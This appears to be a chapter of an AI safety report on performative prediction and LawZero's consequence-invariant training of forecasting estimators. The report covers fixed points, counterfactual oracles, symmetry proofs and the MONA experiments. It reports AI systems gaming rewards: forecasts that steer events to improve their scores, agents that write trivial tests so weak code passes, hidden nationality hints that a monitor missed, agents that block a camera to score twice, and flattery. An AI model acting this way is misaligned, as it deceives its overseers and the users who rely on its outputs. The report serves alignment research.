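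## Predictions that change what they predict

An estimator that copied no goals from its training text could still gain from influencing the world if people act on its forecasts. When a trusted forecaster announces that a bank will probably fail, customers withdraw their money, which makes the failure more likely. When an app forecasts a traffic jam, drivers avoid the road and the jam may never form. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative because they change the outcomes they are about.

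A forecast is a fixed point if it is still correct after people have reacted to it. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it has the lowest possible loss on the outcomes its own predictions produce, so retraining on those outcomes would return the same model. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when each model is scored on the outcomes it produces. A stable model is also optimal if predictions don't affect outcomes, but if they do, its loss can be much higher than the optimal model's.

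### A self-fulfilling forecast

Suppose that announcing a probability q makes an event happen with probability

f(q) = 0.1 + 0.8q.

If the estimator announces 0.9, the event happens 82% of the time, so the forecast is too high. If it announces 0.2, the event happens 26% of the time, so the forecast is too low. An announced forecast q is correct only if q = 0.1 + 0.8q, which gives q = 0.5.

The expected squared error is

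(q − f(q))² + f(q)(1 − f(q)) = 0.25 − 0.6(q − 0.5)².

The first term on the left measures how far the forecast is from the event's true probability, and the second measures how uncertain the event is.

| Announced forecast | Probability of the event | Error from inaccuracy | Error from uncertainty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.0025 | 0.21 | 0.2125 |
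| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.0025 | 0.21 | 0.2125 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The only accurate forecast has the worst expected score. A forecast of 1 is slightly inaccurate, but it scores better because announcing it makes the event much easier to predict. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) identifies this as a general problem. Proper scoring rules penalise uncertainty as well as inaccuracy, so a forecaster who can influence events scores better by making them more predictable.

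### Gradient steps and selection

Whether training rewards this influence depends on how it uses the score. Let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The squared error is (y − q)², and its slope with respect to q is 2(q − y) if y is taken as given. On average, that comes to

2(q − f(q)) = 0.4(q − 0.5).

The slope is 0.16 at a forecast of 0.9, so gradient descent lowers the forecast. At 0.1 it is −0.16, so gradient descent raises it. With small steps, the forecast settles at 0.5.

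This calculation leaves out the effect of the forecast q on how often the event happens. Including that effect adds 0.8(1 − 2q), which makes the slope −1.2(q − 0.5). At q = 0.9 the slope is −0.48, and following it would push the forecast up to 1. Ordinary gradient descent doesn't follow this slope, because it treats each outcome as given even when the forecast helped cause it.

Suppose engineers train several models, use each one for a while, and keep the model with the lowest error. A model that announces 0.5 has an expected error of 0.25, compared with about 0.24 for a model that announces 0.6 and 0.15 for one that announces 0.9. If the engineers repeatedly copy the best model with small variations, the forecasts will move towards 0 or 1. The engineers may only have wanted accuracy, but their comparison rewards influence because each model's forecasts affect the events used to score it.

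The engineers could avoid this by announcing one model's forecasts and scoring the other models privately on the same events. If the announced forecast is 0.5, a private forecast of 0.9 has an expected error of 0.41, so it scores worse than a private forecast of 0.5. Selection rewards influence only if a model's forecasts can change the events used to score it.

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show that gradient steps of the first kind converge to a nearby fixed point if the forecast's influence is weak enough. They also list training methods that would instead favour the best-scoring forecast, such as reinforcement learning on the realised score and learning a table of the average score that each possible forecast receives. A search over training settings can have the same effect if it compares models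 by their total score over a period of use.

### Experiments on hidden incentives

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether adding a selection step could make a system start to exploit its influence over its data. They call an incentive hidden if influencing the data would improve a system's performance but the system behaves as if it wouldn't. They built two very simple tests in which a system that discovered the incentive would almost certainly act on it.

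In the first test, a system repeatedly predicts two random numbers, both with an average of zero. The intended solution is to predict zero for both. But if the system predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other stops varying on the next step. Predicting just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error on the current step, but removes the other number's variance from the error on the next step.

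The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point but raises the next one by a full point. The researchers set the training algorithm to count only the current reward, so the agent should always defect.

Systems trained in the ordinary way, including the predictor trained by gradient descent, almost always passed. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a system in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the systems often failed both tests. Failures were more common when selection happened more often and when the population was larger, probably because a larger population was more likely to include an unusual system that selection could copy.

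Q-learning, which estimates the reward that follows each action, failed the second test without any selection step. In three of five runs, the agent cooperated about 80–90% of the time. Because the agent usually repeated its previous action, cooperation mostly followed cooperation, and the estimates gave it credit for rewards that the previous move had produced. A forecaster that learned from its own record which announcements scored well could make the same mistake.

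Krueger and colleagues also proposed a remedy called context swapping, which moves each system between copies of the environment so that a different system benefits from its influence. This reduced failures to nearly the ordinary level in both tests, although agents in small populations with very frequent selection still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Context swapping did not work well in a more realistic simulation of news recommendation. There, showing an article raised a user's interest in its topic, and users who liked the articles they saw came back more often. Population-based training improved the recommender's accuracy faster, but it also changed users' interests faster and to a greater extent. At equal accuracy, it changed interests more than ordinary training did only above 60% accuracy, which suggests that only fairly capable systems could exploit the incentive.

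The researchers designed these environments so that influence would improve performance, so the results don't show how often this happens in practice. The first test is still useful evidence about estimators, because it is a prediction task scored by squared error. It supports the argument that gradient descent doesn't reward influence on later events, and shows that a common way of tuning models can undo this protection. Engineers could introduce the same pressure if they chose between saved versions of an estimator by how often their published forecasts came true. LawZero's design forbids this and allows only comparisons on fixed data.

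### Forecasters that maximise their expected score

An estimator that chose answers to maximise its expected score would exploit its influence on events even without a selection step. Oesterheld and colleagues model this case with an expert, human or artificial, who knows how each announced forecast would affect the event. They prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations in which a fixed point exists (a forecast that is accurate once announced) but another forecast scores better. Under fairly mild assumptions about how events respond to forecasts, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point.

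The size of the error depends on how much the forecast influences the event. Suppose the fixed point is 0.8 and raising the forecast by ten percentage points raises the event's probability by one point. The best forecast under squared error is then about 0.84, although the event happens about 80% of the time. If the fixed point is just above 0.5 and raising the forecast by ten points raises the probability by five, the best forecast is 1, although the event happens only about 75% of the time. The researchers also simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes and found that errors of more than 5–10% were common.

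Changing the scoring rule helps only in limited cases. Oesterheld and colleagues show that with two outcomes, a suitable rule can make the error as small as desired. But such a rule must penalize the same mistake far more heavily at some probabilities than at others, so a model trained with it might be accurate near two-thirds but inaccurate near one-half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can remove the error. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) proposes simple rules that discourage manipulation, but its theoretical model adds audits.

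Boeken and colleagues suggest subtracting the event's uncertainty from the score, so that only inaccuracy counts. In the worked example, this would give a forecast of 0.5 an error of zero and a forecast of 1 an error of 0.01. Since nobody knows the true uncertainty, the scorer has to estimate it from n repetitions of the event under the same forecast. If the event happens in a fraction p̂ of them, the corrected error is

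(p̂ − q)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1).

This needs at least two repetitions, so it could work for daily traffic forecasts but not for a forecast of whether a particular bank will fail this year.

It is uncertain whether an estimator would behave like this expert. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that a system trained only on historical data might match its answer to its model of the world without considering how the answer would affect the world. If its model does account for that effect, only a fixed point would be consistent. They also caution that inner misalignment is possible even if training favours fixed points.

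### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

One way to remove the incentive is to score a system only when its answer can't affect anything. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed this for oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. In their design, a random process occasionally hides the oracle's answer from everyone. An automated system then waits for the outcome and scores the answer. In all other cases, people read the answer but the oracle's reward is zero. Write E for the event that the answer is hidden, I_E for a number that is 1 if E happens and 0 otherwise, and S for a proper scoring rule. The reward for giving answer o about a quantity F is

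R = I_E · S(F, o).

The oracle does best by giving the expected value of F in a world where nobody sees its answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) confirms this with a causal diagram in which the world where people read the answer doesn't affect the oracle's reward. The oracle therefore gains nothing by manipulating its readers, even if it is intelligent enough to do so.

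The drawback is that the oracle's answers can be wrong when people read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Each company made a fixed profit if nobody saw the forecast, and 70% of that profit plus 60% of the forecast if people did. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones. For a company that would make 6 without a forecast, the network learned to forecast 6, but the company made 7.8 when that forecast was published. The self-consistent forecast would have been 10.5.

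For some questions, the useful prediction is what would happen if nobody read the answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that a warning is most useful when it describes what will happen if nobody acts on it, because people can then prevent the danger. But training a real oracle to give such warnings would mean sometimes hiding a correct warning and letting the disaster happen. *Counterfactual Planning* describes a variant that hides answers only inside the system's planning model. This avoids having to let real disasters happen, but the answers are only as good as the model.

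The scoring system must also be able to check the outcome. If doctors ask whether a treatment will work, someone has to give the treatment even when the answer is hidden. Armstrong and O'Rourke add that nobody can be allowed to ask a second oracle the same question when the first oracle's answer is hidden, because the first might anticipate this and predict the effects of the second answer.

An estimator trained on fixed records is like a counterfactual oracle in that nobody acts on the answers it gives during training. It might therefore learn to forecast as though nobody would read its answers, which would make its published forecasts systematically wrong. This would be especially damaging in a guardrail, because a forecast that assumes nobody reads an answer leaves out the effects of releasing it.

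### Asking what each answer would cause

LawZero's solution, proposed by Fornasiere and colleagues, is to include the announced answer in the question. Engineers would ask the estimator how likely an event would be if the system gave a particular answer q, whatever answer it might otherwise have given, and repeat the question for different values of q. In the worked example, the correct replies are 0.1 for q = 0, 0.5 for q = 0.5 and 0.9 for q = 1. Each question has one correct reply, so the estimator does not have to choose a fixed point.

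Bengio and colleagues formalise this by treating the announcement as an intervention, written do(q), in which something outside the system sets the announced value. If forecasters usually announce a high risk only for weak banks, observing a high forecast is evidence that a bank is weak. The probability of failure after such a forecast therefore reflects both the bank's existing weakness and any panic the forecast causes. An intervention, by contrast, gives no evidence about the bank's existing weakness, so any change in the probability of failure comes only from the announcement.

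Separate code can then search for a value of q that matches the estimator's reply. In the worked example, it would find 0.5. The code should keep the other replies private, since announcing them would also have effects.

These replies are hard to check because the system can announce only one forecast for each event. If it announces 0.5, nobody learns what would have happened if it had announced 0.9. Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting accurate replies remains an open problem.

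Scoring only the reply that people can check would create a new incentive to mislead. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, an event has a 50% chance under one action and a 25% chance under another, and a user picks the action with the higher forecast. With honest forecasts, the user picks the first action and the expected squared error is 0.25. If the forecaster falsely gives the first action a 20% chance, the user picks the second and the expected error falls to 0.19. The false forecast is never tested because the user doesn't take the first action. An estimator asked about different announcements could mislead in the same way if its score depended on published forecasts.

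Randomly varying the announced forecast across many similar events would be a direct check. If the estimator's replies in the worked example are right, the event should happen about 26% of the time after a forecast of 0.2 and about 74% of the time after 0.8. But this would mean deliberately publishing forecasts the system expects to be wrong, which might be acceptable for traffic but not for bank failures. The small staged experiments Bengio and colleagues suggest would be safer.

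Engineers could also check some replies without publishing anything, by asking about past events such as last year's valve fault. The reply should be the same for every q. But this check doesn't test whether the estimator correctly predicts the size of a real effect.

### Choosing among fixed points

Accuracy doesn't settle which forecast to announce when there are several fixed points. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper whose AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. If the system announces p, the probability of a run is

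f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all correct once published, but the bank is much safer if the newspaper publishes 0.1. A forecaster trying to minimize expected squared error would be indifferent between 0.1 and 0.9, because the outcome is equally predictable in both cases. Even a perfectly accurate forecaster can therefore strongly influence what happens.

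LawZero has suggested two kinds of rule for this choice. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a rule that ignores consequences, such as picking the most uncertain forecast. In the bank example, that would be 0.6, the closest to even odds. Bengio and colleagues instead let the surrounding code choose by explicit criteria that people can audit, including which forecast is safer. The safer forecast for the bank would presumably be 0.1.

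The safety rule seems clearly better for the bank, since a rule that ignores consequences would raise the chance of a run from 10% to 60% without making the forecast more accurate. But the safety rule makes the whole system choose between outcomes, even if the estimator has no preference. People can inspect the rule, which is an advantage over a goal hidden in the network, but they still have to agree on which outcome is better. They would probably agree about a bank run, but not about an election in which a forecast could affect turnout. The system could avoid choosing by withholding its forecast, although silence can also affect events.

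Sometimes there is no fixed point. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which an event never happens if the forecast is at least 0.5 and always happens if it is lower. Bengio and colleagues would let the code announce a forecast that is as close to consistent as possible. In this example, that is about 0.5, which is still wrong by about 50 percentage points. Their approach therefore needs a limit on how large a mismatch the system may publish.

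Boeken and colleagues offer a better option for forecasts that affect events only through people's reactions. For an epidemic, the system could publish one forecast for if officials impose social distancing and another for if they don't. Both can be correct, whichever policy the officials choose. This works less well when the forecast affects the outcome through many people's reactions, as in a bank run.

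### Retraining on the results

Even if each training run uses a fixed dataset, later datasets may contain events that earlier forecasts influenced. Bengio and colleagues allow such events in the dataset for a later run, but not as feedback in the current one.

Suppose each new estimator in the worked example learns the frequency that its predecessor's forecast produced. The forecasts would move from 0.9 to 0.82, 0.756 and 0.705, and the gap to 0.5 would keep shrinking by a fifth each round. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges in this way if the loss is well behaved and the data don't react too strongly to the model. In their example with no fixed point, the forecasts alternate between 0 and 1 forever. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) extends the idea of stability to neural networks, and *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of the field,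 reports that retraining them can also reach stability. The survey also describes methods that prevent large jumps between rounds.

A company may not want its model to reach a stable point. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which retraining converges to the model with the highest performative loss, as it does here at 0.5. This is a failure for a company that wants the lowest loss, but it is the desired result for an estimator, because any forecast with a lower expected error would be inaccurate.

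The bank example is more worrying. Retraining moves the forecast towards 0.1 if it starts slightly below 0.6, and towards 0.9 if it starts slightly above. The process isn't biased towards a bank run, but a small early error could cause one. Retraining therefore can't replace an explicit rule for choosing among fixed points.

Retraining can also lead a model to treat an effect of earlier decisions as a fact about the world. Krueger and colleagues cite a medical model that predicted a lower risk from pneumonia for patients with asthma, because those patients had received more intensive treatment. Doctors who relied on the model might have treated such patients less and put them in danger. Similarly, if an estimator announced a high risk for a bank and the bank then failed, the estimator's successor might overestimate the risk to similar banks. LawZero could reduce this problem by recording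 each announcement alongside the outcome. But if the estimator always announces its best estimate, it will mostly announce high risks for banks that were already weak, and the records will contain little evidence about what the announcements caused.

Selection could also return through the market. Customers choosing between several companies' estimators would probably prefer the one whose published forecasts had most often come true. That would reward estimators for making events more predictable, even if every company trained its estimator only on fixed data. Comparing the estimators on events that their forecasts could not have affected would remove this reward.

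## Training that ignores the consequences of predictions

One reward for influencing events disappears when estimators are compared only on events that their forecasts could not have affected. LawZero wants to remove all such rewards. Its condition, consequence invariance, requires that training never favour one estimator over another because of what its predictions cause. Bengio and colleagues state this condition as a rule that engineers can check by reading their training code, and as a mathematical symmetry that allows proofs but is much harder to check.

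### The rule for engineers

The rule covers the objective, the procedure that updates the network's parameters, and the choice of which checkpoint to keep. None of these may contain a signal that rewards, penalises, ranks or selects an estimator because of the consequences of releasing its answers. The rule applies whether those consequences have already happened or someone only predicts or wants them.

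To illustrate the problem, LawZero describes a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and wants to predict the result. The player can be right by predicting a defeat and then losing on purpose. This works only because the player can still affect the match, so it would not work if the player had to work out the score of a match from last year.

The rule prohibits reinforcement learning that rewards an estimator for what its answers lead to. It also prohibits training on user ratings, because a rating is a consequence of the answer, and an estimator could earn high ratings by telling people what they hoped to hear. The same rule is why engineers can't choose between checkpoints by their published forecasts. Fornasiere and colleagues add that the rule excludes objectives based on anticipated future performance. For example, an objective could not favour an answer because giving it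 made next month's questions easier in a simulation.

The rule applies to good consequences as well as bad ones. If an estimator's answers about a chemical plant led to an accident, engineers could not penalise the estimator for causing it, because training it to prefer safe outcomes would still train it to have preferences about outcomes. Bengio and colleagues rely instead on the guardrail and the code around the estimator to prevent harm.

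Engineers may still train an estimator to predict consequences, including those of its own answers. For example, they can ask it how likely an accident is if it releases a certain figure. They can then penalise its reply for differing from the posterior probability, but not because releasing the reply would make an accident more likely.

The rule is hard to combine with some safety testing. If engineers trained twenty estimators, simulated the effects of each one's predictions and kept the least harmful estimator, they would be selecting on predicted consequences. A company that scraps an estimator after an accident and trains a replacement is doing something similar, but more slowly. One such decision exerts very little selection pressure, but hundreds might favour estimators whose harm is hard to trace.

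### Shuffles of the future

Suppose a lottery will draw one of 1,000 equally likely tickets next week, and that Ann holds ticket 7 and Ben holds ticket 12. Each possible world in which ticket 7 wins can be matched with an equally probable world that has the same past but in which ticket 12 wins. An estimator with no stake in the draw should treat the two sets of worlds alike, but one that favoured Ann might treat them differently.

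Bengio and colleagues call this kind of matching a consequence shuffle. Formally, it is a map σ that sends each possible world to a possible world and meets three conditions:

- It is invertible, so no two worlds go to the same place.
- It preserves the prior, so P₀(σE) = P₀(E) for every event E.
- It leaves the past fixed. The past consists of the training data and everything that could have caused them. The future is everything else, including the answers the system releases and whatever they affect.

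If y is the statement "ticket 7 wins", then σy is "ticket 12 wins". Write σQ for the estimator that answers each question as Q would answer the shuffled version:

(σQ)(y | x) = Q(σy | σx).

The condition in each of the following definitions must hold for every permitted shuffle σ. An estimator Q is invariant if σQ = Q, so it gives a question and its shuffled version the same probability. An objective J is invariant if J(σQ) = J(Q). A training process is invariant if an update is as likely to turn σQ into σQ′ as to turn Q into Q′.

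LawZero requires the objective and the training process to be invariant, but not every estimator produced during training. A randomly initialized network might give ticket 7 a 40% chance and ticket 12 a 10% chance for no reason, so almost no estimator would be invariant at the start. An invariant estimator can also be inaccurate, such as one that answers 50% to every question.

LawZero's framework always permits many shuffles, because it represents chance as independent random bits, which work like coin flips. Swapping heads and tails for any set of future coins preserves the prior. But a shuffle can't always exchange a statement with its opposite. If a bank has a 5% chance of failing, no shuffle can exchange "the bank fails" with "the bank survives", because the two have different probabilities.

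The symmetry rules out the main thing the engineering rule forbids, which is rewarding an estimator for the effects of its release. Suppose two estimators are equally accurate, but releasing A makes ticket 7 more likely to win and releasing B makes ticket 12 more likely to win. An objective that rewarded a win for Ann would give A a lower loss than B. If swapping the tickets turns A into B, then J(σA) differs from J(A), so the objective is not invariant. Bengio and colleagues argue informally for a general version of this but do not prove it as a theorem.

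An objective can also follow the engineering rule but break the symmetry. For example, an objective that counted errors about ticket 7 twice would ignore what predictions cause, but it would not be invariant.

### Why the posterior is invariant

The target of training, the Bayesian posterior Pₙ, is always invariant. The proof starts from the definition of conditional probability:

Pₙ(σy | σx) = P₀(σx and σy and Dₙ) / P₀(σx and Dₙ).

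The dataset Dₙ belongs to the past, so the shuffle leaves it unchanged and σDₙ = Dₙ. The top of the fraction is therefore the prior probability of the shuffled version of "x and y and Dₙ", and the bottom is that of the shuffled version of "x and Dₙ". Because the shuffle preserves prior probabilities, the fraction equals

P₀(x and y and Dₙ) / P₀(x and Dₙ) = Pₙ(y | x).

Data rule out a world because of its past. A shuffle matches worlds that have the same past, so the data either keep both or rule out both. If two matched worlds started with equal probability, they remain equally probable.

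This is useful only if training leads to the posterior, so Bengio and colleagues require the posterior to be the objective's only minimum. Suppose an objective had a second minimum, at an estimator that matched the posterior on every recorded event but favoured Ann in questions about next week. Both would have the same loss, so chance details of training would determine which one resulted. A loss that only compared answers with records would have this problem, because existing records can't be used to check answers about the future. The objective therefore has to cover every question the estimator might receive.

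One invariant objective is the weighted average of each answer's squared distance from the posterior:

J(Q) = Σ w(x, y) [Q(y | x) − Pₙ(y | x)]².

Suppose every question has a positive weight, and each question has the same weight as its shuffled version. The posterior also gives both the same target, so replacing Q with σQ only changes the order of the terms in the sum. Engineers can't calculate the posterior, so they can't calculate this objective directly and need a substitute that has the same minimum and keeps the symmetry.

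### Separating the past from the future

Training on questions about the future creates another difficulty, because an error in a forecast could distort what the estimator believes about the past. Suppose an estimator gives probability m to "the plant's valve is faulty" and f to "the plant will leak". If a faulty valve leaks half the time and a sound one never does, consistency requires f = 0.5m. A natural penalty for inconsistency is

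(f − 0.5m)².

Suppose the records support m = 0.6, so f should be 0.3, but the estimator's forecast is only 0.1. The slope of the penalty with respect to f is −0.4, so gradient descent raises the forecast, as it should. But the slope with respect to m is 0.2, so gradient descent also lowers m. The estimator's estimate about the valve would move away from what the records support because its leak forecast was too low.

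Bengio and colleagues suggest preventing this with a stop-gradient, a standard instruction that makes the training program use a value but treat it as a constant when it calculates slopes. The objective then has two parts:

J(Q) = J_past(Q_past; Dₙ) + J_future(Q_future; sg(Q_past)).

The first part fits the estimator's beliefs about the past, including its beliefs about causal mechanisms, to the data. The second part makes its predictions about the future agree with those beliefs, and the stop-gradient, written sg, prevents the second part from changing the beliefs to match the predictions. In the example, f would rise to 0.3 and m would stay at 0.6. The method works only if the same mechanisms operate in the past and the future, so that what the estimator learned about old valves also applies to new ones.

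The paper also forbids any training signal from passing back through a released answer. A training program might simulate what happens after the system announces a forecast. If it then adjusted the system based on how changing the forecast would change the simulated outcome, it would push self-fulfilling forecasts towards 0 or 1.

The stop-gradient may not fully separate past from future in practice. If a single network produces both m and f, they share many parameters, so an update meant to raise f could also change m. Training on the records would tend to correct this where the records determine m, but not where they leave it uncertain. Using separate networks would avoid the problem, but the network for the future would lack some of what the network for the past had learned.

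### The random walk

Accuracy alone doesn't prevent a system from steering events when many forecasts would each be correct once announced. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a marker that moves left or right along a number line, one step at a time. Before each step, the system announces a probability q that the marker will move right. The marker then moves right with probability q, except that this probability can't go below 25% or above 75%. Any forecast from 25% to 75% is therefore correct once announced, so the system could steer the marker without ever making an inaccurate forecast.

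Suppose the marker is at zero when engineers release the estimator, and the prior treats left and right alike. Swapping left and right throughout the future is then a permitted shuffle. It turns a step to the right from position 3 into a step to the left from position −3, so an invariant estimator must satisfy

Q(right | z) = Q(left | −z) = 1 − Q(right | −z).

Let b(z) = Q(right | z) − ½ be the estimator's push to the right when the marker is at z. The condition then becomes b(−z) = −b(z), which implies b(0) = 0.

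To bring the marker to 3 from anywhere, an estimator would have to push right from every position below 3, including 1 and −1. An invariant estimator can't do this, because if it pushes right at 1, it must push left at −1. It could push the marker away from zero on both sides, but the marker would be equally likely to reach −3 or 3 first.

An estimator can satisfy the mirror symmetry and still steer the marker towards zero, for example by forecasting 25% at every positive position and 75% at every negative one. In the long run, the marker would spend about 78% of its time within one step of zero. If the forecast were always 50%, the marker would eventually wander arbitrarily far away. The marker was released at zero, so the estimator that steers it back there behaves as if it preferred to keep things as they were.

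Other shuffles besides the mirror can be permitted. Suppose the forecast for each step is a separate quantity, and the prior makes high and low forecasts equally likely at every step. Then swapping left and right for the fifth step alone is a permitted shuffle. The swap doesn't change where the marker is before that step, so an estimator that is invariant under it must give left and right equal chances at that step, wherever the marker is. The same argument applies to every step, so the only possible forecast is 50% everywhere, which also rules out steering to zero.

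How much invariance rules out therefore depends on which shuffles exist. In a second example, the marker moves around a ring, and a random shift after release makes every position equally likely. Shuffles can change the shift, so an invariant estimator can't single out any position as a target. In general, if an outcome has 99 equally likely alternatives and shuffles connect them all, an invariant estimator can't favour that outcome over the others, so the outcome's chance is at most 1%. With only one alternative, the limit is 50%. Bengio and colleagues call this dependence on the number of such alternatives a critical caveat but don't analyse it.

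### Weaknesses of the definition

Invariance depends on the prior. If the prior assigned probability 1 to the system announcing forecasts that pull the marker towards 3, the posterior would predict those forecasts and still count as invariant. Bengio and colleagues conclude that any definition the posterior always satisfies must depend on the prior in this way. They therefore assume separately that nobody has designed the prior or selected the data to steer events.

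The definition also doesn't constrain a future event that the past already determines. If the past determines that an eclipse will happen on a certain day, every world with that past contains the eclipse, so no shuffle can remove it. This is mostly harmless, because an estimator can't steer an event that its answers don't affect.

A more serious gap concerns uncertain events that have no natural counterpart. A bank failure with a 5% chance has the same probability as many other sets of worlds, and a shuffle could exchange it with any of them if they have the same past. But most of these sets are arbitrary combinations of coin flips that can't be described in a statement of reasonable length. The definition compares answers only when the estimator can receive both questions, so shuffles involving these sets add no constraint. The harms that people most want to prevent are probably more like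 the bank failure than like a winning lottery ticket, which has hundreds of obvious alternatives.

A violation is difficult to detect from outside. A tester would have to find a shuffle that moves the relevant event and can be expressed as a question. Even then, unequal answers from one estimator wouldn't show that its training broke the requirement, since an invariant process may produce lopsided estimators as long as it produces their mirror images equally often. Testing this would take many training runs. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that black-box tests can hardly certify the property, and hope to design an objective that has it by construction.

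They suggest that giving equal weight to shuffled questions would automatically satisfy the whole training requirement. This seems right for an estimator that stores each answer separately in a table, but doubtful for a neural network, whose updates could be asymmetric even with a symmetric objective. For example, a network might learn about ticket 7 faster than about ticket 812 because small numbers are more common in its data.

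Bengio and colleagues also have not worked out exactly how the rule relates to the symmetry. They argue that an objective that rewards outcomes is not invariant, but they have not shown that the stop-gradient construction, which they offer as a way to satisfy the rule, satisfies the symmetry. For now, the formal results describe an ideal that an actual training program might only resemble.

### Earlier proposals for myopic training

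Fornasiere and colleagues call the signal they want "myopic", meaning it concerns only the accuracy of the current answer. Researchers had already proposed myopic training for agents. In 2014, Paul Christiano described approval-directed agents, which take the action that an overseer would rate most highly instead of the one that leads to the most reward later. In *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed a similar idea into a training method at Google DeepMind.

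An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent learns to maximise its current reward plus all the rewards that follow. In state s, a MONA agent instead learns to choose the action a that maximises

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's approval. The overseer judges how useful the action seems for the rest of the task, without seeing what it leads to. The agent can still learn long plans, but only ones whose steps make sense to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that such an agent has an incentive to control its current state, reward and approval, but no incentive to control later ones.

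They tested this in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but trivial, so that poor code would pass. The model trained with MONA scored lower on the reward used in training, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

In the second setting, a model summarised loan applications without stating the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right decision. The ordinary agent learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, and a monitor failed to detect this. The MONA agent did about as well as an agent can without using nationality.

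The third setting was a grid on which an agent had to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. An agent that blocked the camera could push in a second box and score twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, examined the released results for neural-network agents and found that they cheated this way 91.5% of the time under ordinary training and never under MONA. Heath then replaced the ideal approval signal with one learned from examples. In short trial runs, the best version still never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the ideal signal. Heath attributes the drop to too little training.

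MONA depends on keeping real outcomes out of the approval signal. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the loan decisions that a frozen copy of the model made from each summary, the agent again learned to hint at nationality. This supports LawZero's decision to exclude predicted as well as actual consequences, because a score based on a simulated outcome can also reward influence.

The proposals block different kinds of influence:

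| Training method | What the score depends on | Influence it can still reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | Current and later rewards | Anything that raises a reward, now or later |
| MONA | Immediate reward and the overseer's approval | Harmful single steps, including misleading the overseer |
| Armstrong and O'Rourke's hidden answers | Outcomes when nobody reads the answer | Interference with the automated scoring |
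| Consequence-invariant training | Fixed data and consistency with them | None, if engineers follow the rule |

A myopic forecaster, which ignores later scores, would still have an incentive to make self-fulfilling forecasts, because such a forecast can improve its own score immediately. Similarly, Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA can't stop a chatbot from flattering its users when flattery earns approval in a single reply. Consequence invariance is stricter than myopia because it excludes immediate effects as well as later ones.

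This strictness limits an estimator less than an agent. MONA may prevent an agent from discovering excellent strategies that its overseer doesn't understand, such as a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts at first thought was a mistake. An estimator's task is to be accurate about fixed data, so it loses no useful reward by ignoring the effects of its answers. The main loss is feedback from real use, which would be a quick way to correct its mistakes.

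### Does withholding a reward prevent a goal?

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the formal paper, describes an estimator that "has no stake in the outcomes its predictions bring about". The version of the paper dated twelve days later says the estimator "is given no stake". The later wording is more accurate because an estimator could acquire a stake that nobody gave it, even though engineers control what training rewards.

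The MONA experiments provide some evidence that withholding a reward works. In the program-writing setting, the MONA agents tried the same kind of cheating as the ordinary agents during training, but cheating brought them no benefit, so they didn't learn to do it. These experiments were small and tested behaviour that an agent would have to learn from reward, so they provide little evidence about a goal that a network already has or acquires in some other way.

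Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA removes the incentive for multi-step cheating but doesn't guarantee that an agent won't cheat, since a model with a character of its own might do so anyway. They also cite Richard Ngo's objection that a network may learn to do its own optimising even when its training is myopic. In *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith argues that training models to pursue long-term goals makes scheming more likely, even if each training episode is short. This warning applies more to MONA, whose overseer rewards steps towards distant results, than to an estimator, which isn't trained to bring about any result.

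Invariant training could also produce a goal by chance. If a training process yielded an estimator favouring Ann in half of its runs and one favouring Ben in the other half, it could be perfectly invariant, because it would favour neither overall. But every run would produce an estimator with a goal. Similarly, a pencil balanced on its tip falls in some direction even if nothing favours one direction over another.

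The requirement that the posterior be the only minimum rules out such goals only if training reaches that minimum. Before then, a goal could survive if it affected only answers to questions that rarely or never appear in training. Even without a reward for outcomes, such a goal might come from chance, from human text, or from a learned optimiser that began by pursuing accuracy.

Consequence invariance is still valuable because it removes rewards for outcomes, which are the best-documented way that training produces goals. Without those rewards, an estimator would have to acquire a harmful goal with no training signal to identify the outcomes the goal favours. Bengio and colleagues argue that this is very unlikely, because serious harm would take many coordinated errors and training would not select for that coordination. Their argument depends on how rare estimators with such errors are among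 all those with a similar loss, and on whether ordinary training might favour them by accident.

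## Are dangerous estimators too rare for training to find?

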